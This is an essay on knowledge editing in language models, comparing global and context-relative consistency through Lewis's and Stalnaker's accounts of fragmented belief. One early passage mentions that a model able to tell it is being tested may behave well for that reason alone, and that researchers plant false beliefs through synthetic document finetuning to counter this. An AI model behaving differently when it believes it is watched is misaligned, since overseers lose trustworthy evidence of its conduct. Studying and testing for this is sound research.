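# Fragmented belief and context-relative consistency as a standard for edited language models

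## What an edit changes, and two standards of consistency

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many facts from their training text. Some of these facts are wrong, and others go out of date. Since the early 2020s, researchers have worked on knowledge editing, also called model editing, which aims to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. An edited model may state the new fact when answering one question but reason from the old fact when answering another.

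In the 1980s David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker described this pattern in people. They argued that a person's beliefs can be split into fragments, each consistent in itself, which guide behaviour in different situations and may contradict one another. If edited models are like that too, it is unclear whether all of a model's beliefs should have to be consistent with one another, or only those it uses in the same kind of situation.

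### Replacing the object of a fact

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, giving (s, r, o*). In an example from Cohen, Biran and colleagues' *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, a model holds that Lionel Messi (s) plays for (r) Paris Saint-Germain (o), and the edit replaces Paris Saint-Germain with Inter Miami (o*). In practice, an editing method only changes the model's output on a particular prompt, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. For example, it makes the model continue "Beyoncé's latest album is" with a different title. This doesn't determine what else should change as a result.

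An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model meant to make it treat one stated fact as true, whether or not it is. Safety researchers sometimes plant falsehoods. For example, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions one remedy: making the model believe it is not being tested.

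There are three common ways to edit a language model. One is a weight edit, a small, targeted change to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ROME, in which researchers treat one block of the network as a memory of paired keys and values and write a single new association into it.

Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, is further training on many generated documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that take the new fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained on 40,000 such documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and markers, the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated answers.

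The remaining way is to state the fact in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the parameters, so it is an edit only in a loose sense, and its effect lasts only while the prompt is present.

These routes also differ in how much information they give the model. A weight edit normally supplies a single triple. Slocum and colleagues begin SDF with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact holds, including background and some of the fact's implications. For their comparison, they split the description into single-sentence claims and gave those to a weight-editing method, but people don't usually use such methods this way. An SDF model may get a consequence right because it appeared in a training document, whereas a model edited with one triple has to infer it from what else it has learned.

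### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, a model "believes" a fact, or "treats it as true", if it is disposed to answer and act as if the fact were true. This definition implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. Sutradhar and Roger use "believe" in the same way, and the usage has a precedent in Stalnaker's 1984 account, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). On that account, a person believes something if they are inclined to do what would generally get them what they want, supposing that this belief and their other beliefs were true.

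The phrase about other beliefs causes a problem when those beliefs contradict this one. They cannot all be true, so the account no longer specifies any way of acting. Applying the account to one fragment at a time avoids the problem.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it is useful to describe models as having beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and asked 16 different questions about each case. Some questions required a probability, others a decision or a bet. From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number for the case, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of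 cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve them.

That is good evidence that the concept of belief is useful for describing capable models. It also counts somewhat against fragmentation, since the same number worked for questions framed in quite different ways. But these models were unedited, and the beliefs concerned a patient or a game described in the prompt. A fact stored in the parameters, perhaps alongside an older rival, is a harder case. Slocum and colleagues report that an edited model relied on a false law of gravity when solving physics problems but rejected the same law when asked to criticise a text. On the dispositional account, there is no plain yes or no answer to whether the model believed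 the law, because it had the disposition in only one of the two settings.

### Edit scope and the usual aim

The edit scope is the set of prompts on which an edit should change the model's answer. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an edit that makes "Boris Johnson" the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" Rewordings of the question are in scope, and so are questions that the new fact settles, such as which country Johnson is prime minister of or whether Theresa May is the UK PM. A question about which continent a mountain is on is out of scope. The difficult prompts are close to the boundary. For example, after an edit to the class of one warship, the USS Lawrence, the answer for the USS Sumner should stay the same, although the two questions look almost identical.

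Editing research usually aims to change the model's answers about a fact, its rewordings and its consequences, and nothing else. The parts of this aim are usually called reliability (the model gives the new fact), generality (the change carries over to other prompts) and specificity or locality (unrelated answers stay the same). Papers differ on how far generality extends. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) includes only rewordings. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact.

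Cohen and colleagues had already argued for the wider reading. The standard tests checked the new fact, its paraphrases and some unrelated facts, so an editing method could score well even if the edited model gave Messi's club as Inter Miami and his league as the French one. Their list of knock-on changes includes Messi's country of residence, which does not strictly follow from his club, since a footballer could live in one country and play in another.

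Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they specify it by example, with a dataset that marks some prompts as in scope and others as out. Someone therefore has to decide which prompts belong in scope. Their general definition of scope, the inputs whose true answer the edit affects, does not remove the need for this decision. For a deliberately false edit, "true" can only mean true in a single, consistent imagined world where the edit holds.

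### Why the aim assumes one body of belief

After the Messi edit, the model believes that Messi plays for Inter Miami, and it already believed that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer, the North American league. Together these imply that Messi plays in Major League Soccer, which conflicts with the model's old belief that he plays in the French league. By the usual standard, a model that still answers "the French league" has failed, even though the edit contained nothing about leagues. That verdict depends on treating beliefs that three separate prompts may have elicited as a single body of information and checking them against each other. Someone who thinks different prompts could draw on different bodies of information would want to know more before calling it a failure.

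Classical belief revision theory, the branch of logic that studies how a rational agent should change its mind, makes the same assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the theory's dominant model, which dates from 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a single set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Revising the set means adding the new sentence and removing whichever others must go to keep the set consistent. Hase and colleagues argue that editing research has inherited this goal and its old difficulties. Consistency requires giving up some belief but doesn't determine which. An edited language model could drop the belief that Messi plays in France, or it could keep that belief and conclude that Inter Miami plays in France. Most people would find the second revision silly, but it is consistent. Hase and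 colleagues' own example has no obvious answer. A model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude either that both are American or that both are Canadian.

### Global and context-relative consistency

An agent is globally consistent if everything it believes, across all contexts, could be true at once. A context is a type of situation, task or prompt in which one body of information guides what the agent does. That body of information, which is internally consistent, is a fragment. A description of the agent's beliefs has to include the contexts because, as Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access*, a list of what someone knows does not explain their behaviour without the conditions in which they can access it. Context-relative consistency requires only that the agent's beliefs within each context could be true at once, even if beliefs from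 different contexts conflict.

Suppose a model with the Messi edit is used as both a football quiz partner and a travel planner. In the quiz, it places Messi at Inter Miami, in Major League Soccer, with home matches in Florida. Asked to plan a weekend for a fan who wants to see Messi play at home, it books a hotel in Paris, picks the Paris Saint-Germain stadium and looks up the French fixtures. The statements within each task are consistent with each other, but the two sets cannot both be true, since Messi does not play for both clubs. The model is therefore consistent relative to context but globally inconsistent. A planner that booked the hotel in Paris and then gave directions to a stadium in Florida would fail both standards.

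So the weaker standard still forbids a good deal. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, splits the ordinary demand for consistency into two assumptions: that an agent has one belief system guiding all its behaviour at a given time, and that the parts of a belief system must be consistent with each other. One can reject the first assumption and keep the second, as the weaker standard does. What the standard permits depends heavily on how one divides up the contexts. If every prompt counted as its own context, almost any model would pass.

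Closure is different from consistency. A body of belief has closure if it includes everything that follows logically from the beliefs in it. A model might place Messi at Inter Miami and Inter Miami in Major League Soccer, but answer "I don't know" when asked which league Messi plays in. The model has failed to draw a conclusion, but it hasn't contradicted itself.

People often fail to draw conclusions that follow from their beliefs. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) describes someone whose television goes dark in a power cut, and who then goes upstairs to check email on a computer that runs off the same supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls closure an unrealistic idealisation, and *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) builds a theory of decision around everyday standards of rationality that do not require it. As Egan reads them, Lewis and Stalnaker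 kept closure within each fragment and gave it up only for the belief system as a whole. Context-relative consistency, as defined above, does not require closure even within a fragment.

The distinction between consistency and closure matters in practice for edits. When researchers ask that the consequences of an edit change, they want the model to stop giving the old answer, which is a matter of consistency, and to start giving the new one, which takes closure. A model that gave no answer about Messi's league would meet only the first requirement.

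### Describing a model and judging it

The claim that edited models are fragmented needs different support from the claim that their fragmentation is acceptable. Experiments can test the first claim by checking whether a model's answers sort into a few bodies of information, each consistent and each used in contexts that one can identify in advance. The second claim depends on what the model ought to do. Suppose developers correct the maximum safe dose of a drug, and the model then gives the new figure to doctors who ask for it but writes the old one into hospital software. That model would be fragmented, and no hospital should accept it. A model can also lack fragmentation where it would be useful. For example, a falsehood planted for a test might spread through everything the model does, when its developers would have much preferred to confine it to one context.

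*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether language models meet norms of consistency from the prior question of whether those norms apply to them at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is not, because no norm of rationality applies to it. The paper argues that a model that has only learned to continue text is closer to the toaster, because its job is to match text that is full of contradictions. Further training for truthfulness gives the model's internal states a new standard, truth, which contradictory beliefs cannot all meet.

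If this is right, it favours global consistency, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, however different the contexts in which they operate. But the argument is much weaker for edits that are false by design. In those cases the developers have already set truth aside for one fact, and it is up to them how far the falsehood should spread.

An edited model therefore raises three questions that must be answered separately: how the model behaves in the contexts where someone has tested it, what global and context-relative consistency would each require of it there, and in which contexts the edit should apply.

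## A street and a railway in Princeton: Lewis's account of inconsistent belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs cannot all be true. If the street is within 20 degrees of east-west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north-south, the angle between them is at least 50 degrees, so they are not parallel to within 20 degrees.

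In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks, everything follows from a contradiction. An argument is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Lewis's three beliefs cannot all be true, so there is no possible situation in which they are all true and "Princeton is in France" is false. The argument from his beliefs to that conclusion is therefore valid, as is the argument to any other conclusion. If Lewis had believed whatever followed from his beliefs taken together, he would have believed everything. He didn't, and an account of his beliefs has to explain why the contradiction had so little effect on his other beliefs.

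Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, and another his belief about the railway's. Both included the belief that the street and railway were parallel, so the fragments overlapped, but no fragment included all three beliefs. He was inclined to think that each fragment is closed under classical logic. He admitted that this view "would take some strenuous defending", but his main argument does not depend on it.

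On this account, something is true according to a person's beliefs as a whole if and only if it is true according to at least one fragment. Reasoning is therefore safe only within a single fragment. If someone combines premises from two fragments that disagree, the conclusion may belong to no fragment, in which case the person does not believe it.

### The fragments as sets of possible worlds

Philosophers often represent a state of belief by the possible worlds it leaves open, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. A person in that state believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every one of those worlds. Four worlds are enough for Princeton if one drops "roughly", as Egan does, and allows only two directions. Each world below has two letters, the first for the street and the second for the railway:

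- EE: both run east-west.
- NN: both run north-south.
- EN: the street runs east-west and the railway north-south.
- NE: the street runs north-south and the railway east-west.

"Nassau Street runs east-west" is true in worlds EE and EN, "The railway runs north-south" is true in NN and EN, and "They are parallel" is true in EE and NN, so there is no world in which all three are true.

Now let fragment A contain only the world EE and fragment B only the world NN.

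| Sentence | True in A? | True in B? | True in some fragment? | True in every fragment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs east-west | yes | no | yes | no |
| The railway runs north-south | no | yes | yes | no |
| The street and railway are parallel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The street runs east-west and the railway runs north-south | no | no | no | no |
| All three of the original beliefs | no | no | no | no |

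Lewis believes each of the three sentences, because each is true in some fragment, but he does not believe their conjunction. He doesn't even believe the conjunction of the two directions, that the street runs east-west and the railway runs north-south. The two could be true together, but no fragment contains both.

On this model, Lewis also has beliefs that he did not list. In fragment A the street runs east-west and the railway is parallel to it, so the railway runs east-west too. Lewis therefore believes that the railway runs north-south and also believes that it does not, but he never believes the conjunction of the two.

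A more cautious rule would count only what all the fragments agree on. It takes the intersection of their contents instead of the union, which the generous rule takes. Under the cautious rule, Lewis would believe that the street and the railway were parallel, and whatever follows from that, but would have no belief about which way either ran. He had to make the same choice between rules for stories that contradict themselves, such as Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity*, which he thought changed its conception of time travel part way through. In *Truth in Fiction PS*, a postscript to his essay on truth in fiction, he drops the intersection, which he had suggested earlier, and favours the union, though he adds that nobody has to choose once and for all.

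In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed several logics for "humans (or machines) with limited reasoning capabilities". One of them resembles Lewis's account and treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) describes these minds as sets of worlds, called frames of mind. The agent explicitly believes whatever is true throughout at least one frame, so its explicit beliefs are the union of the beliefs in each frame, as in Lewis's account. The logic also defines the result of pooling the frames, which is the set of worlds that belong to all of them. Lewis's A and B have no world in common, so pooling them leaves no worlds. Every sentence then counts as true, including the conclusion that Princeton is in France.

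### Adding the contexts

The two sets of worlds don't yet determine what Lewis will do, so Egan adds some behaviour to the story. On Nassau Street, if someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get from either one to the other, he walks at right angles to the one he is on. Egan then imagines a counterpart who has the same two fragments and differs only in using them the other way round, so he points along the street when he is on it.

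An agent's state is therefore a set of pairs, each consisting of a context and a set of worlds:

{(c₁, W₁), (c₂, W₂), …, (cₙ, Wₙ)}

Lewis's state is {(on Nassau Street, A), (on the train, B)}. Both standards of consistency are now easy to write down:

- **Context-relative consistency:** each of the sets W₁, …, Wₙ contains at least one world.
- **Global consistency:** at least one world belongs to all of the sets, so W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ is not empty.

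Any agent that meets the global standard also meets the context-relative one. Lewis meets only the context-relative one.

Global consistency still allows the sets to differ, as long as they don't conflict. Elga and Rayo describe someone who can spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in "mt" for a crossword. This person has information in one situation but lacks it in another, and a single world can still fit both. Elga and Rayo record such differences in an access table, which lists conditions and the information available in each. They describe a perfectly coherent agent as one whose table has a single row. This standard is much stricter than global consistency because it rules out gaps as well as conflicts.

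Representing beliefs as sets of worlds is stricter than requiring context-relative consistency in one respect, because it makes beliefs closed under logical consequence. If some sentences are true in every world of a set, whatever follows from them is also true in every world of that set. A single set of worlds therefore cannot represent the model whose beliefs include Messi's club and the club's league but not Messi's league. Representing that model would require dividing its context into smaller ones or treating its beliefs as a list of sentences.

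### What Lewis gives up

Lewis was writing mainly to criticize relevant logicians, not to describe the psychology of belief. These logicians reject some classical inferences because the premises have too little to do with the conclusion. Some of them defended this by arguing that a sentence can be both true and false. If "it is raining" is both true and false, then "it is raining and it is not raining" is true, and inferring an arbitrary falsehood from it leads from truth to error.

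Lewis flatly denied that anything could literally be both true and false. But he took seriously a milder proposal, that a sentence could be both true and false according to some body of information, such as a person's beliefs, a data bank, an encyclopedia or a novel. He listed four things one could reasonably ask of the notion "true according to a body of information":

- Whatever the body of information explicitly affirms is true according to it.
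- Some of what follows from those statements is true according to it as well.
- A contradiction does not, at least not always, make everything true according to it.
- A sentence is false according to it exactly when the sentence's negation is true according to it.

The union of the fragments satisfies all four. All of Lewis's stated beliefs about Princeton are true according to his beliefs, as are their consequences within each fragment, but "Princeton is in France" is not.

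The relevant logicians needed a fifth condition, that an "and" sentence is always true exactly when both its parts are, and an "or" sentence exactly when at least one part is. The table above shows the rule for "and" failing. The rule for "or" fails when neither fragment settles a question, such as whether the railway has a single track. Each fragment is closed under classical logic, so it contains "the railway has a single track or it does not", but neither fragment contains either half.

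Lewis gave up the fifth condition because he doubted that any useful notion could satisfy all five. Pooling the fragments and drawing every classical consequence preserves the rules for "and" and "or" in the Princeton case, but only because everything comes out true. Taking the intersection of the fragments avoids that result, but some of what the person explicitly believes no longer counts as true. Lewis thought the intersection satisfied every condition but the fifth, though his own example suggests otherwise. "Nassau Street runs east-west or the railway runs north-south" is true in fragment A because of its first half and true in fragment B because of its second. The whole sentence is therefore true in the intersection, but neither half is. This breaks the rule for "or" and gives a further reason to share Lewis's doubt.

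Lewis loses the rule for "and" only across fragments. On the train, he can still combine any beliefs he holds there, and he can use all of classical logic to do it. This limits a loss that may otherwise seem serious, since putting two beliefs together is about the simplest inference there is.

### Belnap's alternative: one store and a weaker logic

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap worked on the same problem for a computer that answers questions from a database. People make mistakes when they enter data, so the database eventually contains a contradiction. Belnap kept the database whole and changed the logic that the computer uses to reason from it.

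*On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains that Belnap's logic separately tracks positive and negative information about each sentence. A sentence has one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) gives the example of a lost dog. "The dog is a golden retriever" is true only, "the dog is male" is false only, and "the dog was lost near the city theatre" is neither, because nobody has supplied a location. If two witnesses disagreed about whether the dog wore a collar, "the dog wore a collar" would be both. *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) credits Belnap with seeing that the values can be ranked in two ways, by truth and by amount of information. "Both" ranks highest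 for information, though a user who wants to know about the collar might find it no more helpful than "neither".

Suppose one person tells Belnap's computer that the railway in Princeton runs north-south and another tells it that the railway does not. The sentence gets the value "both". The ordinary rule for "and" still applies, so "the railway runs north-south and it does not" counts as both true and false for the computer. On Lewis's account nobody believes that conjunction, but Belnap accepts it and limits what can be inferred from it. In his logic, an inference is valid only if its conclusion must count as true for the computer whenever all its premises do. The inference from the railway contradiction to "Princeton is in France" fails this test, so the computer does not draw it.

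The same test rules out some inferences that everyone uses. One of them goes from the premises "the railway runs north-south" and "either the railway does not run north-south, or north lies along the tracks" to the conclusion that north lies along the tracks. If the computer has conflicting information about the railway, the either/or sentence can count as true just because someone denied that the railway runs north-south, and then nothing supports the conclusion. The inference is therefore invalid in Belnap's logic, and because rules of logic are general, the computer cannot rely on it even for subjects where its data contain no conflict. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* describes this as the loss of modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", with "if p then q" read as "not p, or q". Lewis on the train can still draw the conclusion about north,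 because fragment B contains no contradiction.

Each approach suits a different situation. Belnap's computer has to answer whoever asks, and it may have no way of telling which entries belong together, so a cautious logic is sensible. Lewis's approach preserves all of classical logic but works only if something reliably keeps the fragments apart. He thought this could be how a body of information is stored or how it is used. He noted that Belnap "declines to suggest" that people and the computer might solve their similar problems in similar ways.

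### Why a single inconsistent store predicts the wrong behaviour

Belnap's logic shows that a store of information can be useful even if it contains a contradiction. Lewis might therefore not have needed fragments to explain his inconsistent beliefs. Perhaps he had a single set of beliefs that contained a contradiction, and a logic that stopped the contradiction from implying everything.

Egan objects that a single store of beliefs gets Lewis's behaviour wrong. If beliefs are supposed to explain what people do, that store has to explain everything Lewis does, both on the street and on the train. It would have to represent him as thinking that Princeton has an impossible layout. It's hard to say how such a person would act. He might give up, choose directions at random or start reading about non-standard geometry. Lewis does none of these things. On the street he acts like someone with one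 ordinary picture of Princeton, and on the train like someone with another.

So dropping the requirement that beliefs be consistent doesn't help if we keep a single store, because a single store leaves out the difference between the street and the train. Egan prefers to compare Lewis's beliefs to an atlas from which Lewis selects a map, an image borrowed from the philosopher Seth Yalcin.

This is a strong argument against using Belnap's logic to describe Lewis, though not against using it in a database. Someone could reply that Lewis has one store of beliefs but retrieves different parts of it in different places. Lewis's own account doesn't specify where the beliefs are kept, so the reply is hard to distinguish from it if he retrieves one consistent part on the street and a different consistent part on the train.

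In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that once psychologists know which cues lead a person to use which beliefs, fragments add nothing to the explanation. Without that knowledge, he thinks, calling a fragment "active" only repeats that the person is acting on it. In his version of Lewis's example, a man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west and that the two are parallel. Norby puts the two beliefs about direction in one fragment and the belief that the streets are parallel in another. Magellan therefore believes the conjunction of the two directions, whereas Lewis, who groups the beliefs in his own example differently, does not. The three beliefs alone do not determine which grouping is right, so the fragments have to be worked out from behaviour.

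Norby is right that a fragment explains nothing if we identify its context only after seeing what the person did. But grouping beliefs into fragments lets us predict more than a list of which memories each cue brings back. If Lewis, on Nassau Street, says that the street runs east-west and that the railway is parallel to it, we can predict from fragment A that he will say, there and then, that the railway runs east-west. The list alone doesn't support that prediction unless we add that what comes back together has to be consistent and that Lewis can reason from it, which is most of what he meant by a fragment.

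### When the fragments meet

Lewis eventually noticed the conflict. He writes that "once the fragmentation was healed," he immediately came to think that Nassau Street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest. That direction is 45 degrees from each of the old ones, outside his 20-degree margin, so he gave up both earlier beliefs about direction. He kept the belief that the two were parallel, the only one of the three that both fragments shared.

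The new belief was in neither fragment. In the formal model one would have to add a fifth world, in which both lines run diagonally, and put it in place of A and B. Nothing in Lewis's account required this outcome. He could have settled on either fragment, or kept both directions and decided that the lines were not parallel after all. Egan calls the process defragmentation and regards the question of how to do it well as open. Checking the evidence for each belief and dropping the weaker one seems reasonable to him, but he knows of no general theory. (Whether a person is always better off without fragments is also disputed.)

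The model with the Messi edit, used as both a quiz partner and a travel planner, has a similar pair of fragments. In the quiz it uses worlds where Messi plays for Inter Miami, and in travel planning it uses worlds where he plays for Paris Saint-Germain. On Lewis's account, the model believes that Messi plays for Inter Miami and believes that he plays for Paris Saint-Germain, but does not believe that he plays for both. In both contexts it believes everything the two fragments agree on, such as that Messi is a footballer.

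Whether such an edit has worked then depends on whether the new fact must be true in some fragment or in every fragment. A researcher who asks a single quiz question and gets "Inter Miami" has shown that it is true in some fragment. To show that it is true in every fragment, the researcher would have to ask questions from every context where the edit should apply, and this model would fail on the travel plans. The old fact would fail the same test because of the quiz. The model therefore believes both facts by the first standard and neither by the second.

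Egan's argument also suggests how to distinguish a fragmented model from a merely confused one. A fragmented model would name Inter Miami throughout the quiz and Paris Saint-Germain throughout the travel planning. If a model switched between the clubs from one quiz question to the next, with nothing in the questions to explain the change, it would be wrong to call it fragmented.

A model might detect the conflict if one conversation included both the quiz and the travel plan. It could then correct the plan, but a new conversation would normally start with both fragments unchanged. A lasting repair would take another edit or more training, and the developers would have to decide which fragment to keep. They couldn't compromise between Inter Miami and Paris Saint-Germain the way Lewis could settle on a direction between his two old ones.

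## A chess player who gives bad advice: what counts as a context

Lewis's two fragments guided him at different times, one on the street and the other on the train. Stalnaker described someone whose fragments guide him at the same time, a shrewd chess player who can't put what he knows into words. Egan calls the player Ron and has him play expert chess in the common room of his house while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

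We have to credit Ron with sound beliefs about strategy to explain his moves, and with bad ones to explain his advice, because he means what he tells his classmates. He plays and gives advice at the same time and in the same room. If a context were only a time or a place, Ron would hold contradictory beliefs within one context and fail even the weaker, context-relative standard of consistency. The two cases differ in the task, choosing a move or advising someone else, so a description of Ron has to pair each fragment with the kind of behaviour it guides as well as with the circumstances. Stalnaker's 1984 statement of the view, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, already allows for this, since it lets a person be in two stable belief states at once.

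A single reply from a language model can also involve two tasks. Suppose a user asks for a short article about Messi and a program that fetches his team's results. A model with the Messi edit might name Inter Miami in the article but write a program that fetches Paris Saint-Germain's results. This is a contradiction within a context if the context is the whole conversation, but not if each task is a separate context.

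Contexts can differ even when the subject is the same and the task is nearly the same. In Egan's example, Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music*. When someone asks her for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When someone asks whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions require the same piece of information, but Lucille can recognise it but not recall it. No single degree of belief predicts both her hesitation and her confident yes.

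Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack who can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number. They compare him to a phone book sorted by name, which has the same listings as one sorted by number but is nearly useless for finding out whose number you have. Whether a person can use information also depends on how they have to respond. They discuss a patient with a visual disorder who could not describe the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but who posted the card through the slot without difficulty.

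Like the crossword solver who couldn't think of "dreamt", Lucille and Jack have gaps but do not contradict themselves. Ron's case is more serious because his play and his advice conflict.

### Why Stalnaker needed fragments

Stalnaker also had a theoretical reason for dividing beliefs. He took the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, which implies closure, as in each of Lewis's fragments. A person with a single set of worlds would therefore believe everything that follows from their beliefs, however long the proof, which is absurd. For example, the rules of chess and the position of the pieces determine whether a move lets the opponent force checkmate, so anyone who knew the rules and could see the board would know this too and would never blunder.

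In a more urgent example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he should look. But standard decision theory treats Watson as certain of every logical truth, which implies that he would learn nothing from the note and that the small effort of looking would be wasted.

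Mathematics is also a difficulty, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so every believer would believe all of them. Stalnaker replied that ignorance of mathematics is really ignorance about language. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* gives the example of someone who seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's view, this person doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" is true. The sentence could have meant something else, so it is false in some possible worlds, and a person can fail to rule those worlds out.

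Stalnaker saw that this reply was not enough. A student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, so closure implies that the student knows all of them. To avoid this result, Stalnaker proposed that the student's knowledge is divided into fragments. If the axioms are in one fragment and the rules in another, neither fragment alone yields the theorems, and the student deduces them by putting the two together.

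### Access tables

Elga and Rayo use an access table to apply this picture to a particular agent. The table lists the agent's elicitation conditions, which are situations where it has to choose what to do, such as having to answer a certain kind of question. Beside each condition is the information the agent can use there immediately. To predict what the agent will do, we find the row for its present condition and assume it will act to satisfy its desires, given the information in that row. In the full version of the model, each row contains a set of probabilities instead of a list of facts, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value according to those probabilities.

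Lucille's table has two rows.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to Lucille |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the youngest child's name | Nothing about the name |
| Someone asks whether the name was Gretl | The youngest child's name was Gretl |

A table for an edited model can have the same form. The one below describes an imaginary model with the Messi edit.

| Elicitation condition | Example | Information available to the model |
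|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which club does Messi play for? | Messi plays for Inter Miami |
| Reworded question | Whose shirt does Messi wear on match days? | Messi plays for Inter Miami |
| Two-step question | In which league does Messi's club play? | Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain |
| Request to criticise the claim | Find the errors in the sentence "Messi plays for Inter Miami." | Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain |

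Each row is consistent on its own, but the first two conflict with the last two. If the rows are genuine contexts, the model meets the context-relative standard and fails the global one. Describing Slocum and colleagues' model would also take at least two rows, because it used a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text.

The last row needs care, because asking the model to find errors makes it more likely to report some. If it objects just as readily to "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", it is probably only complying with the request, and its objections are poor evidence of what information it has.

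An access table does not describe how the agent produces its answers. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Similarly, the third row of the model's table would be correct whether the model worked out the league from an old belief about the club or had learned the league separately.

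### The triviality objection

Elga and Rayo point out that a table with very narrow conditions would only list what the agent does. Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"* (2021) raises the more general worry that, whatever a person does, some pairing of information with situations will fit it. Fragments would then explain nothing, and no agent could fail the context-relative standard.

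The consistency standard weakens quickly as the number of contexts grows. Suppose researchers ask the edited model ten questions, and each answer fits either Inter Miami or Paris Saint-Germain but not both. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers. If all ten questions belong to one context, only two patterns are consistent. If the researchers divide the questions into two contexts beforehand, four patterns are consistent. If every question is its own context, all 1,024 are.

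Limiting the number of contexts doesn't solve the problem, because two are enough to make any of the 1,024 patterns consistent if researchers choose them after seeing the answers. They can put every question that got an Inter Miami answer into one context and every question that got a Paris answer into the other.

Norby thinks fragmentation cannot avoid this kind of objection. If calling a fragment "active" only means that the person is acting on it, then it is empty to say that people behave as if a belief is true whenever its fragment is active.

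A defender could make the weaker claim that if you believe something, you will behave as if it is true in some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of things you merely accept for the moment. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You may know that the tooth isn't gold, but carry on as if it were to keep the conversation moving. Language models often do something similar. An unedited model will write a story in which Messi plays for Inter Miami if a user asks for one, and nobody would conclude from the story that the model believes it.

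This is a good objection to Lewis's generous rule, which counts a single row as a belief. Elga and Rayo don't count it. They think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief to a fragmented agent when its access table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with that belief. Going along with a remark about a gold tooth, or writing one story, is not enough. Their rule is vague about how much is enough, so some edited models will be borderline cases. For those, giving the table is more informative than saying whether the model believes the fact.

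Norby also argues that fragments don't match any division psychologists have found in the mind. Memories about animals, for example, appear to depend on a different system from memories about tools. He imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus might bring back the beliefs about octopuses but not the one about arachnids. All three beliefs concern animals and may belong to the same memory system, so the boundary between the fragments would fall within that system.

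### Two ways to limit contexts

One reply to Norby is that fragments are real parts of the mind, which psychologists can investigate. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose that people store information in separate data structures that the mind can access independently. A contradiction triggers revision when it occurs within one structure, but need not when it occurs between two. They suggest that people file information mainly by the surroundings in which they learn it. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, you should recall it faster when something reminds you of Bar Bert.

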